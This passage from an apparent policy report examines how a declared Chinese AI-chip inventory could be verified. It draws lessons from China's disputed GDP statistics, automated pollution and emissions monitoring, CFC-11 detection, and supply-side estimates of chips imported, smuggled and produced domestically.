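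Outsiders could settle some of these arguments if the bureau still published the data it once did. Researchers used to work with the survey returns of individual industrial firms, but the bureau restricted access after 2007, and the survey no longer reported each firm's value added after 2008. The bureau was also fairly open to outside economists a decade ago, according to *The problem with China's unreliable data* (2025).

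Chen and colleagues found that large firms' share of official industrial output fell by about six percentage points between 2013 and 2016. This is odd, because more firms should become large in a growing economy. The official total could be right only if small firms and the self-employed had grown unusually fast. The bureau may have a good explanation, but outsiders cannot check it because the bureau does not release its data on individual small businesses.

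The bureau suspended the youth unemployment rate in 2023 and then redefined it. This is a milder case, because the new series has not hidden high unemployment for long. Gordon reports a rate of just under 18% for July 2025.

Beijing also discourages independent estimates of growth. In December 2024 Gao Shanwen, chief economist at SDIC Securities, told a panel in Washington that nobody knew China's true growth rate, and speculated that it had averaged around 2% over the previous two or three years. By January he no longer held his post and had gone quiet in a chat group of Chinese economists. The timing suggests that he was punished but doesn't prove it. Rhodium Group reports that censors have also acted against Chinese economists who posted similar views on social media.

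Gao called his number speculation, so it adds little to the evidence on growth. His case is more useful for judging who would speak up about a false declaration. A Chinese engineer who spoke up about missing chips could expect at least as much trouble as an economist who questioned GDP. BOFIT's *Forecast for China 2026–2028* (2026) lists both censorship and poor data among the reasons China's economy is hard to assess.

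### When a proxy helps

A proxy is useful only if the reporting government can't control it and its relationship to the reported quantity is close and stable. Few of the indicators in the GDP dispute meet both conditions.

| Proxy | Who could influence it | What weakens its link to output |
|---|---|---|
| VAT receipts | Beijing, which sets the tax rules and publishes the totals | Tax cuts and changes in enforcement |
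| Bank loans | Beijing, through state-owned banks | Stimulus lending |
| Electricity use | Local officials and grid companies | A shift from factories to services |
| Night-time light | Almost nobody | New satellites, and cities already too bright for the sensor |
| Other countries' exports to China | Foreign customs offices | Goods that travel through third countries |

Whether an indicator is a good check depends on who might be falsifying the figure. VAT receipts are a good check on local officials, who would have to pay for every false yuan, but a poor one on the central government, which compiles the total. Local officials can also distort electricity data, as the party secretary in Fuzhou did by moving a cryptocurrency mine's power use into other categories.

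For the second test, suppose a proxy has always grown by 0.8% for each 1% of GDP growth. This year it grew by 4%, so an analyst infers that GDP grew by 5%. If the economy has changed and the proxy now grows by 1% for each 1% of GDP growth, GDP grew by only 4%. An analyst who didn't know about the change would see nothing wrong with the figure if the government falsely reported 5%.

Adding more proxies doesn't always help, because several may share the same fault. For example, factory output, electricity use and freight would all fail to reflect a boom in services, and analysts could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

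### What carries over to a count of chips

A chip inventory is much easier to check than GDP, provided that the inspector is allowed in and the building has been declared. Statisticians estimate GDP from surveys, tax records and assumptions about prices, so it can't be inspected directly. A chip has a location and usually a serial number, which lets an inspector resolve a dispute about one building in an afternoon.

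A count of chips by model also needs no deflator, but a total in EFLOPS depends on the number format used, much as real GDP depends on the price index.

However, deliberate deception would be easier with chips than with GDP. Rhodium Group doubts that China's leaders have a secret, accurate GDP figure, because compiling national accounts is too laborious to do twice. The leaders may know that the official figure is too high without knowing by how much. But operators need an accurate list of their chips to run a data centre, so a government could collect the true lists and send a shorter one abroad. The true lists would still exist, so a leak or a surprise inspection could reveal them.

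Estimates of AI compute would probably also come under the kind of political pressure that surrounds GDP. China's representative at the International Monetary Fund has repeatedly urged the fund's staff to make more favourable forecasts of Chinese growth. Beijing benefits abroad when China's economy seems to be growing fast, because investors stay and other governments bargain more cautiously. Under a cap on chips, it would benefit from low compute figures instead, and an international inspectorate could expect similar lobbying to lower its estimates.

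An official total and its growth rate can also be wrong in opposite directions. Rhodium Group (2014) noted that past economic censuses had found enough missing activity to raise China's GDP by up to 17%. CSIS's *Broken Abacus?*, which Rhodium co-founder Daniel Rosen helped write, judged the official level too low. Rosen now argues that official figures have overstated growth since 2022, by enough that actual GDP in 2025 was about 11% below the official level.

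Careful analysts with years of data thus differ by about two percentage points on a single year's growth. A 2% error in China's declared AI capacity for June 2026 would be about 44,000 H100-equivalents, enough to pass the training-compute threshold in California's SB 53 within 90 days. A proxy as imprecise as those for GDP could expose a declaration that left out half the country's chips, but it would miss a 2% omission.

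The GDP tests also have an advantage that a new compute agreement would lack. Each of the main statistical models relies on some official data that its makers were willing to trust. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on provincial figures from before 2008, Clark and colleagues scaled theirs to official growth up to 2012, and Barcelona and colleagues used the official trend. China has never declared its chips, so there is no trusted period to start from. Inspectors would have to count the chips at a sample of sites themselves before they could use any proxy to estimate the rest.

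## Decide how far automatic metering can be trusted: pollution and emissions data

Counting chips by hand at a sample of sites would be slow, and operators could move chips as soon as the inspectors left. Negotiators might prefer automatic instruments, such as power meters that send hourly readings from every large data centre. China has already tried automatic reporting for air pollution. From 2012 it connected its cities' monitoring stations to a live network, and from the end of 2013 it made thousands of large polluters publish hourly readings from automatic sensors. Satellites measure some of the same pollution independently, so researchers can test how much the instruments improved the data.

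### The day the monitors went live

Before the change, a city's environmental bureau collected the readings and sent them to Beijing, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number. It had a reason to, because Beijing judged city leaders partly on air quality. The new network sent readings to Beijing in real time and raised an alert when those from neighbouring stations were inconsistent.

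*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the readings at each of 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the day the station's city automated its monitoring. The air should not change abruptly on that day, so a sudden jump in the readings would probably come from the reporting. The study looked mainly at PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across that make up much of China's smog.

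Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the average reading after automation, and it stayed higher over the following year. The cities kept the same PM10 instruments and measurement method, so new equipment can't explain the jump. Greenstone and colleagues also found no jump in satellite measurements of haze, in weather conditions or in the readings from monitors at US consulates.

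Two other innocent explanations do not fully account for the jump. Many cities automated on 1 January, in the smoggiest season, but the satellite data would have shown a seasonal rise too. Stations also began to need 20 hours of data instead of 12 to report a daily average, but the researchers tested this and found that the new rule could not have produced the jump by itself.

Among the other pollutants, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Officials had little to gain by understating these, because PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time. A technical fault would be unlikely to match officials' incentives so closely.

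Greenstone and colleagues therefore conclude that local officials had been under-reporting and that automation made this much harder. In the 74 cities where they could estimate the jump separately, it was positive in more than 70% but statistically significant in only 33 cities, so the average doesn't establish that any particular city cheated. Under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, but the share of a city's officials convicted of corruption did not reliably predict it.

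Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held up with different weather data and statistical models. They found a jump in the satellite measurements in one part of the sample, but it was too small to matter, and there was none in the full sample. Their work is good evidence that the statistics are sound, but it doesn't test whether the readings after automation were true. A city that stopped only some of its manipulation would still show a jump.

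### The firms that ran the monitors

Some cities still operated the stations and continued to manipulate the readings. The environment ministry found officials spraying water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low.

In 2016 Beijing handed the monitoring stations to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms itself, and assigned each one cities in several distant provinces to keep it from getting too close to local officials. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the cities offered the firms other work, such as running extra monitoring stations in industrial zones. After the reform, the chance that a city signed a contract in a given quarter with the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the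 other five firms. Before the reform, the chance averaged 12.5% across all six firms.

Once a city had signed a contract with a firm whose staff it already knew, its stations reported 3 to 5% less pollution, while satellite estimates did not change significantly. The increase in such contracts also came from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion. Both findings suggest that the contracts reflect more than an innocent preference for familiar staff.

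Satellite estimates are imprecise and could miss a real improvement of 3 to 5%, but two other findings make it unlikely that they did. The gap between station readings and satellite estimates widened by about as much as reported pollution fell, and cities became less likely to punish polluters within 15 kilometres of a station than those farther away. A city that was really cleaning up the air around its monitors would probably have punished nearby polluters more.

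Fisman and colleagues calculate that in the dirtier cities, this collusion undid 65 to 130% of the improvement that better monitoring had brought. That range is rough, because the benchmark improvement comes from another study of an earlier reform. A distortion of 3 to 5% is still much smaller than the 35% jump, so Beijing was better informed with compromised meters than with none. For a cap on chips, though, 5% would be a lot, since even a 2% omission could hide a training run above California's threshold.

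### Sensors in the chimneys

Power companies run their own sensors, so they have more opportunity to tamper with them. In July 2014 China tightened its limit on sulphur dioxide in the exhaust gas of existing coal-fired power stations. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre for most stations, but was set at 50 in "key regions", which include the areas around Beijing and Shanghai.

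Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) collected sensor data from 256 power stations in four provinces for *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*. Reported SO2 concentrations fell by 13.9% on average after the deadline for meeting the tighter standards. They compared the sensor data with measurements from a NASA satellite instrument, but only at 35 stations that dominated the generating capacity within 35 kilometres, because elsewhere the satellite could not separate one station's pollution from its neighbours'.

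| Power stations | Fall reported by sensors | Fall seen by satellite |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 13.9% | not compared |
| 35 isolated stations | 36.8% | 18.3% |
| Isolated, limit cut to 200 | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| Isolated, limit cut to 50 | 50.9% | none |

At the 35 isolated stations, the satellite measured half the fall that the sensors reported. The gap doesn't prove that half the reported fall was fake, because the satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in the area, including emissions from factories that the new limit did not cover. Even an accurately reported fall at the power station would therefore look smaller in the satellite data. When Karplus and colleagues kept only stations with at least 70% of the local generating capacity, the two measurements of the fall in the areas with the milder limit were almost identical, at 26.8% and 27.0%.

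In the key regions, the sensors recorded the largest fall in pollution, but satellite data showed none. Tampering could explain this. Stations there often reported much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data. The penalty for false data had also historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so a manager who could not meet the new standard may have chosen to falsify the data rather than report the excess.

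Other explanations don't involve tampering with sensors. The sensors measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide, not the total emitted, so a station that cleaned its exhaust but ran for longer could truthfully report a fall in concentration without emitting less overall. Operators may also have moved work to dirtier boilers that had no sensor, which would leave the data accurate but incomplete. Nearby factories could have polluted more, although Karplus and colleagues found no sign of this in those factories' sensor data.

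The number of stations is also small. The satellite estimate for the key regions has such a wide margin of error that it could have missed a real fall of nearly a fifth. After the deadline, stations in these regions reported exceeding the limit about half the time, which would be strange if most of them were inventing their readings. The researchers consider manipulation plausible there but "far from universal".

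China's clean-up was real, and the country as a whole may have made the cuts it claimed even if some power stations faked their readings. De Foy, Lu and Streets (2016), in *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals*, found that satellite data agreed well with the official figures for nitrogen oxides up to 2014. For sulphur dioxide, *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter* estimates from satellite data that controls had eliminated about 80% of the pollution that China's coal would otherwise have released.

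### Carbon figures that come from a laboratory

China's carbon market, which opened in 2021, depends less on sensors. A power company calculates its emissions from the energy in the coal it burned and the coal's carbon content, which a laboratory measures from monthly samples. The company must then hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide.

In March 2022 China's environment ministry named four firms that had falsified or mishandled carbon emissions data, according to Caixin's *Government Slams Carbon Emissions Trackers Over Data Fraud* (2022). S&P Global (2022) described the firms as consultants responsible for assessing whether power companies measured and reported accurately, and said their failures ranged from incompetence to falsifying data. China Daily reported that one of them, Zhongtan Nengtou, knew some companies had kept no coal samples from 2019 and 2020 and suggested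 that they submit fake ones. Journalists had reported the firm's falsified data in July 2021, and the ministry later sent out 31 inspection teams.

The rules had made missing samples expensive. A company without them had to assume that its coal contained 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule of energy, a deliberately high value. Suppose a power station burned coal with 10 million gigajoules of energy and a true carbon content of 0.027 (the default is real, but the other numbers are invented):

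- With the true value: 10 million × 0.027 × 44/12 ≈ 0.99 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.
- With the default: 10 million × 0.03356 × 44/12 ≈ 1.23 million tonnes.

The factor 44/12 converts carbon to carbon dioxide. At 50 yuan a tonne, the missing samples would cost the company 12 million yuan. A fake sample could therefore have produced a figure closer to the truth than the official default did, but nobody could check because the coal was gone. The ministry lowered the default in June 2022, and S&P Global reported that this would help reduce the incentive for fraud. An agreement on chips might use a similar rule, such as assuming a data centre ran at full power whenever its meter was off. If the assumption is too harsh, an operator whose meter fails by accident has a reason to invent the missing readings.

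Fraud in environmental testing has continued since then. In April 2026 Shenzhen's environment bureau found that a laboratory had issued three test reports with moisture readings without taking or analysing any samples for them. In September the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said that fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). Neither the Shenzhen case nor Huang's statement was specifically about the carbon market. China Daily's *Noncompliant emitting entities face stiffer fines* (2026) describes new fines of 1 to 5 million yuan for companies that don't hand over their allowances on time, but these do little to deter a company from understating how many it owes.

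China's national carbon totals are also calculated, and for years the national and provincial energy statistics gave different totals. In *The gigatonne gap in China’s carbon dioxide inventories*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012) calculated emissions for 2010 as 7.7 billion tonnes from the national statistics and 9.1 billion from the provincial ones. The gap of 1.4 billion tonnes was as large as Japan's annual emissions. In 1997 the gap had been only about 1%.

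The National Bureau of Statistics attributed the gap between the national and provincial figures to regions using different factors to convert fuels into a common energy unit. That can't be the main reason, because the figures also differed by 747 million tonnes of raw coal before any conversion. Guan and colleagues offer two better explanations: official surveys missed many small mines and factories, as the 2015 coal revision later confirmed, and local officials who exaggerated GDP may have exaggerated energy use to match. The provinces' combined GDP was 9% higher than the national figure and their coal output 8% higher, but their cement and steel output differed by only 2 to 3%. National efficiency targets, however, created pressure to under-report energy use.

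Power stations burned about half of China's coal but accounted for only 2% of the coal discrepancy, probably because the grid meters the electricity they sell. Most of the discrepancy was in coal washing and manufacturing. Large data centres also have metered power supplies, so they may be easier to track than a few racks of chips in a factory or university.

### A banned gas over eastern China

Beijing's reports to other governments are harder to test. By 2023 China had released official greenhouse gas inventories for only five years, the latest being 2014, according to *Behind the Data* (2024) by iGDP, a Beijing think tank. Outsiders can fill the gaps with energy data from BP or the International Energy Agency, but these data follow China's own figures too closely to be an independent check.

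The gas CFC-11 is a better test. Manufacturers used it in refrigerators and insulating foam until scientists learned that it destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end production by 2010 and to report any remaining production. Old foam still leaks the gas, so emissions should have declined slowly. But *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* finds that emissions after 2012 were higher than leaks and reported production could explain, and that unreported production would account for the difference.

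Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11 had increased, after measurements showed the gas disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their pre-2013 level.

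To locate such a source, researchers take frequent samples and use a weather model to calculate where each parcel of air came from. If concentrations are high whenever the wind has crossed Shandong, there is probably a source in Shandong. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* uses this method for another ozone-destroying gas. Its two stations in Zhejiang province were better placed to detect emissions from eastern China than Gosan, the South Korean station used in the CFC-11 work, but a foreign government can use Gosan without China's permission.

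The method is less reliable for measuring amounts. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* compares estimates for a related chemical. One set of air measurements showed China's emissions falling from 24,000 tonnes in 2011 to 15,000 in 2017, and another showed them peaking at only 16,000 in 2014. Estimates based on industry data projected a peak of 26,000 in 2018. The imprecision mattered less for CFC-11 because nobody was supposed to be producing any.

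Outsiders can't tell from the CFC-11 measurements whether Beijing knew about the illegal production. Small factories may have hidden it from the government, as mine owners did with their coal, so China could have sent false reports to the treaty body in good faith. The fall in emissions after the evidence became public suggests that the government could stop most of the production once it had a reason to, although the timing alone doesn't prove that enforcement caused the fall.

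AI chips give off nothing comparable to CFC-11, which has no natural source, stays in the atmosphere for decades and crosses borders on the wind. A working chip gives off heat, but so do an aluminium smelter and an ordinary data centre, and the heat doesn't show what the chip was computing. Nobody could measure that heat from a station in South Korea. A limit would also leave millions of legal chips running, so a foreign government would have to detect a small excess rather than something banned outright. The CFC-11 investigation took years, but a forbidden training run could be over in three months.

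### Who controls the meter

Foreign governments have also run their own instruments inside China. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings from a monitor it controlled. The readings were more detailed than the official statistics and typically showed worse pollution, which led the Chinese public to doubt the official data. Greenstone and colleagues describe this as the start of a major change in how China reported pollution. The embassy could measure the air around it without Chinese cooperation, but it would need permission to put a meter on a data centre in Guizhou.

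Without such access, a foreign government would have to rely on a Chinese network. Someone could distort a reading at several points between the machine and the foreign reader:

| Point in the data path | What happened, or could happen, with pollution | What could happen at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A power station runs boilers that have no sensor | Chips draw power from a second, unmetered line |
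| The sensor | Officials in Xi'an block a sampler with cotton | The operator wires some of the chips around the meter |
| Maintenance | A city gives its monitoring firm other contracts | The operator gives other work to the firm that calibrates the meter |
| Transmission | A bureau omits the worst hours | The operator resends readings from a quieter month |
| Central database | The ministry edits the readings before publishing them | The ministry sends an edited copy abroad |

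Beijing faces the first four problems, and the automation study is strong evidence that it can reduce them. Beijing can compare neighbouring stations, replace a dishonest contractor and punish officials. A foreign government would face the same four problems without any of those powers, along with the risk that Beijing itself could alter the data.

None of these studies establishes that Beijing edited readings from its own network, but it had little reason to, because it had made cleaner air a national goal and needed to know which cities were failing. Under a cap on chips, Beijing would have a reason to give other countries figures that were too low, even if its national platform for monitoring computing facilities was accurate.

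Publishing the data immediately would make later changes harder to hide. China's network updates readings from more than 1,600 air monitoring stations every hour, and many apps and websites republish them, so outsiders can keep copies. But a copy can't reveal a blocked sensor or a change the ministry made before publication. Data centres would probably also object to publishing hourly power use, which could reveal when they were training a model.

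A foreign government would therefore need to inspect the building for unmetered lines, test the meter against a known load and receive its readings before any Chinese agency could alter them. If China refused, a metering network run by Beijing could still stop a city from hiding chips from the ministry, but it would give foreign governments little assurance that the ministry itself was not hiding chips.

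## Check a declared chip inventory against production, trade and smuggling

Foreign governments that can't put their own meters on Chinese data centres can still estimate how many chips those buildings should hold. Almost every chip leaves a trace in the accounts of a factory, a seller or a customs office before anyone plugs it in. A *material balance* adds up those traces and compares the result with the declared stock:

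chips in China = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production − exports − retirements

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimates China's chip production, legal imports and smuggling, as well as the computing capacity that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries. Its figures run roughly to the end of 2025.

| Term | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
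|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Indictments and news investigations |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and estimates of Huawei's output |
| Total in China | 1.8 million | about 1.4 to 2.7 million | Sum of the above |
| Capacity used remotely | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known projects abroad, scaled up |
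| Overall total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

ChinaTalk gives no range for the total in China. The range in the table assumes that the errors in the three terms are independent and so partly cancel. If all three errors were in the same direction, the range would be 1.1 to 3.0 million.

ChinaTalk also converts chips by their 8-bit speed, whereas China's official totals use 16-bit speed (FP16). This makes little difference for the most important chips. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 16-bit speeds for Huawei's two main models, and using those would raise Huawei's contribution by only about 3%.

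### Legal imports

Legal imports are better documented than production or smuggling, because the sellers are listed companies that report their revenue. Nvidia designed several models specifically for China, so there is little doubt about where those chips went. Most of the uncertainty concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide. The slow H20 accounts for about three-quarters of the 2 million chips that China imported legally, but less than half of their computing power.

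Export licences are a much worse guide than sales to how many chips have reached China. The US government approved shipments of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Counting them all as delivered would have raised the estimated total in China by nearly half. But a US official testified in July that "very few" had shipped. Reuters later reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 Nvidia H200s each, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them.

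### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling extrapolate from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Its 90% range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, includes ChinaTalk's lower figure.

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first adds up alleged diversions from legitimate supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that total comes from one US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch then adjusts for chips that may never have reached China and for smuggling that nobody detected. The detection rate matters most, and Epoch considers both 80% and 10% possible. If investigators find 80% of smuggled chips, 100,000 known chips would mean 125,000 in all,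 but if they find only 10%, the total would be a million.

The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could range from about 200 to 12,000. Its median estimate is 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases.

A single case can greatly change these estimates. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers went to a front company, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to the news.

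A material balance can also be done for a single company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or Megaspeed may have kept them somewhere Nvidia did not look.

Chinese public records also contain evidence of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so the buyers had little reason to hide them from their own government. Fifty-six chips are too few for a national estimate, but the records suggest that Beijing could count much of the smuggled stock if it wanted to.

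### Chips made in China

Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate, and nine smaller companies supplied the rest. Outside estimates of Huawei's output have changed a lot. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman cited a reported target of 400,000 chips for that year. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called 800,000 a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 for 2025 and expects 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s.

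Huawei's revenue gives some reason to doubt the new estimate of 800,000 chips. The company earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), which is about $9,400 per chip. Blablová and Rahman put the price of an older and slower Huawei chip at around $16,000, and at that price $7.5 billion would buy only 470,000. Huawei may have given large discounts, or the revenue may leave out chips it installed in its own data centres, but the estimate could also be too high.

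### Retirements

ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out. The error is probably small for now, because most of the stock is new. Even if every foreign chip that China bought legally before 2024 had stopped working, the total in China would fall by only 12%.

Retirements would matter more under an agreement. An operator could report 5,000 chips as scrapped and keep running them, just as mine owners kept running mines that had officially closed.

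### Capacity rented abroad

Remote capacity is the largest and least certain of ChinaTalk's four estimates. ChinaTalk added up known projects, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, then scaled up the total to allow for projects nobody has found. It asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese customers, but none would answer.

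Chinese developers could probably use these chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because data takes too long to travel to and from China, but the distance doesn't slow the connections between chips inside the Johor building, and developers can move their data there in advance. Chinese engineers did so in March 2025, when they flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Fortune (2025) summarised.

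A Chinese developer could use the chips in Johor to break a limit on training without any false entry in China's inventory or Malaysia's, unless companies also had to declare what they rent. Adding rented chips to China's total wouldn't work well, because the same chip might serve a Chinese customer in March and an American one in April.

### Estimating from demand

The day after its supply estimate, ChinaTalk published another by a different analyst, who started from the work that the chips do. Answering users' requests and running other AI services would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips doing this kind of work are active only about 55% of the time, so China would need about 431,000 of them. Training requires roughly 128,000 more, for a minimum of about 558,000. The analyst then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment:

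558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

This matches the supply estimate, and the two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. But the 20% is little more than a guess. The result would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. Training uses an average of only about 34,000 H100-equivalents over a year, so the average total in use is about 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published answer.

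The match therefore adds little confidence in the 2.8 million figure. The minimum of 558,000 is more useful because it doesn't depend on the 20% figure, although it still relies on rough guesses about the workload. If China declared only 300,000 H100-equivalents, including rented ones, it would have trouble explaining how it ran the AI services that outsiders can see.

### Comparison with the official total

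The National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 converts to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's total for chips in China is 1.8 million, 13% higher. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's raises that total to 2.0 million, 26% above the official one. These comparisons exclude remote capacity because the official totals probably do too.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, based on an analysis of customs and production data released in October 2026. This newer estimate is similar to the share implied by ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million, which was about 9% of the world total it used.

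The agreement between the official total and outside estimates is good evidence against gross misreporting. If China had twice the official total, or 3.2 million H100-equivalents, that would be well above the outside range. If officials had exaggerated threefold, China would have only about 540,000, which is less than Chinese companies alone have probably made.

But the comparison can't rule out a large hidden stock. If the true number were 2.7 million, the top of the range, the official total would omit 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what a developer would need to reach Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Even the difference of 0.2 million between the two central figures would be enough for a training run six times California's threshold.

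That difference isn't evidence of hidden chips either. The outside count includes chips that have failed or are still in warehouses, and it leaves out some of the smallest Chinese makers.

The totals could also be close even if they cover different chips. Without smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's figure would be 1.36 million, which is 15% below the official total instead of 13% above it. The comparison therefore can't establish whether Chinese officials count smuggled chips.

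The answer would also help explain why the official total rose by 1.41 million H100-equivalents between June 2025 and June 2026. Huawei made about 0.7 million in that period, based on half of Epoch AI's output estimate for each of the two years. Other Chinese makers might have added 0.15 million, and smugglers about 0.5 million if they kept up the pace that Epoch estimates for 2025. Legal imports were very small. New supply was therefore about 1.35 million with smuggled chips and 0.85 million without them. Nearly all the reported growth could be new hardware if officials count smuggled chips, but if they don't, much of it was probably older equipment that they had only just found.

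### Whether the estimates are independent

The outside estimates share many sources. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk used that number for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about dealers from the CNAS model. Both also used the Supermicro indictment and some of the same newspaper investigations.

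ChinaTalk relied on Epoch AI's data for both legal imports and Huawei. Epoch's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) draws its ownership figures from company disclosures and other analysts' estimates. If Epoch has overestimated Huawei's output, ChinaTalk has probably done so too, and comparing their estimates would not reveal the mistake.

The outside estimates are more independent of the official total. ChinaTalk's article doesn't use that total, and a reader pointed it out in a comment afterwards, so the analysts probably did not adjust their result to match it.

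The official and outside totals could still share a source if the Chinese agencies rely partly on sales data, as CAICT once did. Several Chinese chipmakers are preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a reason to exaggerate their sales. Inflated reports could then raise both totals.

### The Malaysia trade gap

A shipment between two countries should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's statistics. Economists compare these *mirror statistics* to find trade that one side has missed or disguised. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

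The gap is $3.2 billion. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch's estimate of the total smuggled.

In this case the Chinese record was more revealing, because an importer broke no Chinese law by declaring the servers, while an exporter breaking US controls had good reason to disguise them. In 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips.

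Later seizures show how exporters disguise AI servers as other goods. In June 2026 Malaysian customs found 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, declared as electric components. Servers that leave under such labels don't appear in Malaysia's figures for server exports.

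Juniewicz describes the pattern only as consistent with smuggling, and it has other possible explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a factory in Johor sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who resells it to Shanghai, Malaysia correctly records an export to Singapore and China correctly records an import from Malaysia.

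Malaysia makes a lot of servers. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn assembles them in Johor and that Supermicro's new capacity there is up to 5,000 racks a month. Many servers contain no restricted chips, so companies can legally export them to China.

Malaysia's export statistics may also leave out goods that only pass through a Malaysian airport. Some Chinese importers overstate prices to move money out of China. Freight and insurance, which usually count towards the value of imports but not exports, add only a few per cent and can't explain a sixfold difference.

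Prices could help distinguish between these explanations. The 72 seized servers were worth about 230,000 Singapore dollars each, far more than an ordinary server. If the servers China recorded had a similar average value, most of them probably contained AI chips.

The check would be weaker under a cap, because Chinese importers would also have a reason to mislabel servers and Beijing could stop publishing imports by country. The exporting countries' records would become the better evidence, if those countries were willing to enforce the cap.

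### When the chips never cross a border

Trade records also cover a shrinking share of China's chips. Legal imports made up a quarter of ChinaTalk's total for chips in China, and adding Huawei's expected output for 2026 reduces their share to about 17%. The US government can demand Nvidia's sales records but not Huawei's. If Beijing left the same Huawei chips out of both its production figures and its inventory, the balance would show no gap, as with the coal from unlicensed mines.

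Access to chip factories could make up for the missing sales records, but inspectors would have to choose carefully what to count. A factory makes many processors at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, and some of them don't work. The share that works is called the *yield*. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that the yield is below 50% at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

Suppose that inspectors count 10,000 wafers, each with room for 140 processors, and that a finished chip contains two processors, as Huawei's Ascend 950 does. The other numbers are illustrative:

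- At a 40% yield: 10,000 × 140 × 0.40 ÷ 2 = 280,000 finished chips.
- At a 50% yield: 10,000 × 140 × 0.50 ÷ 2 = 350,000 finished chips.

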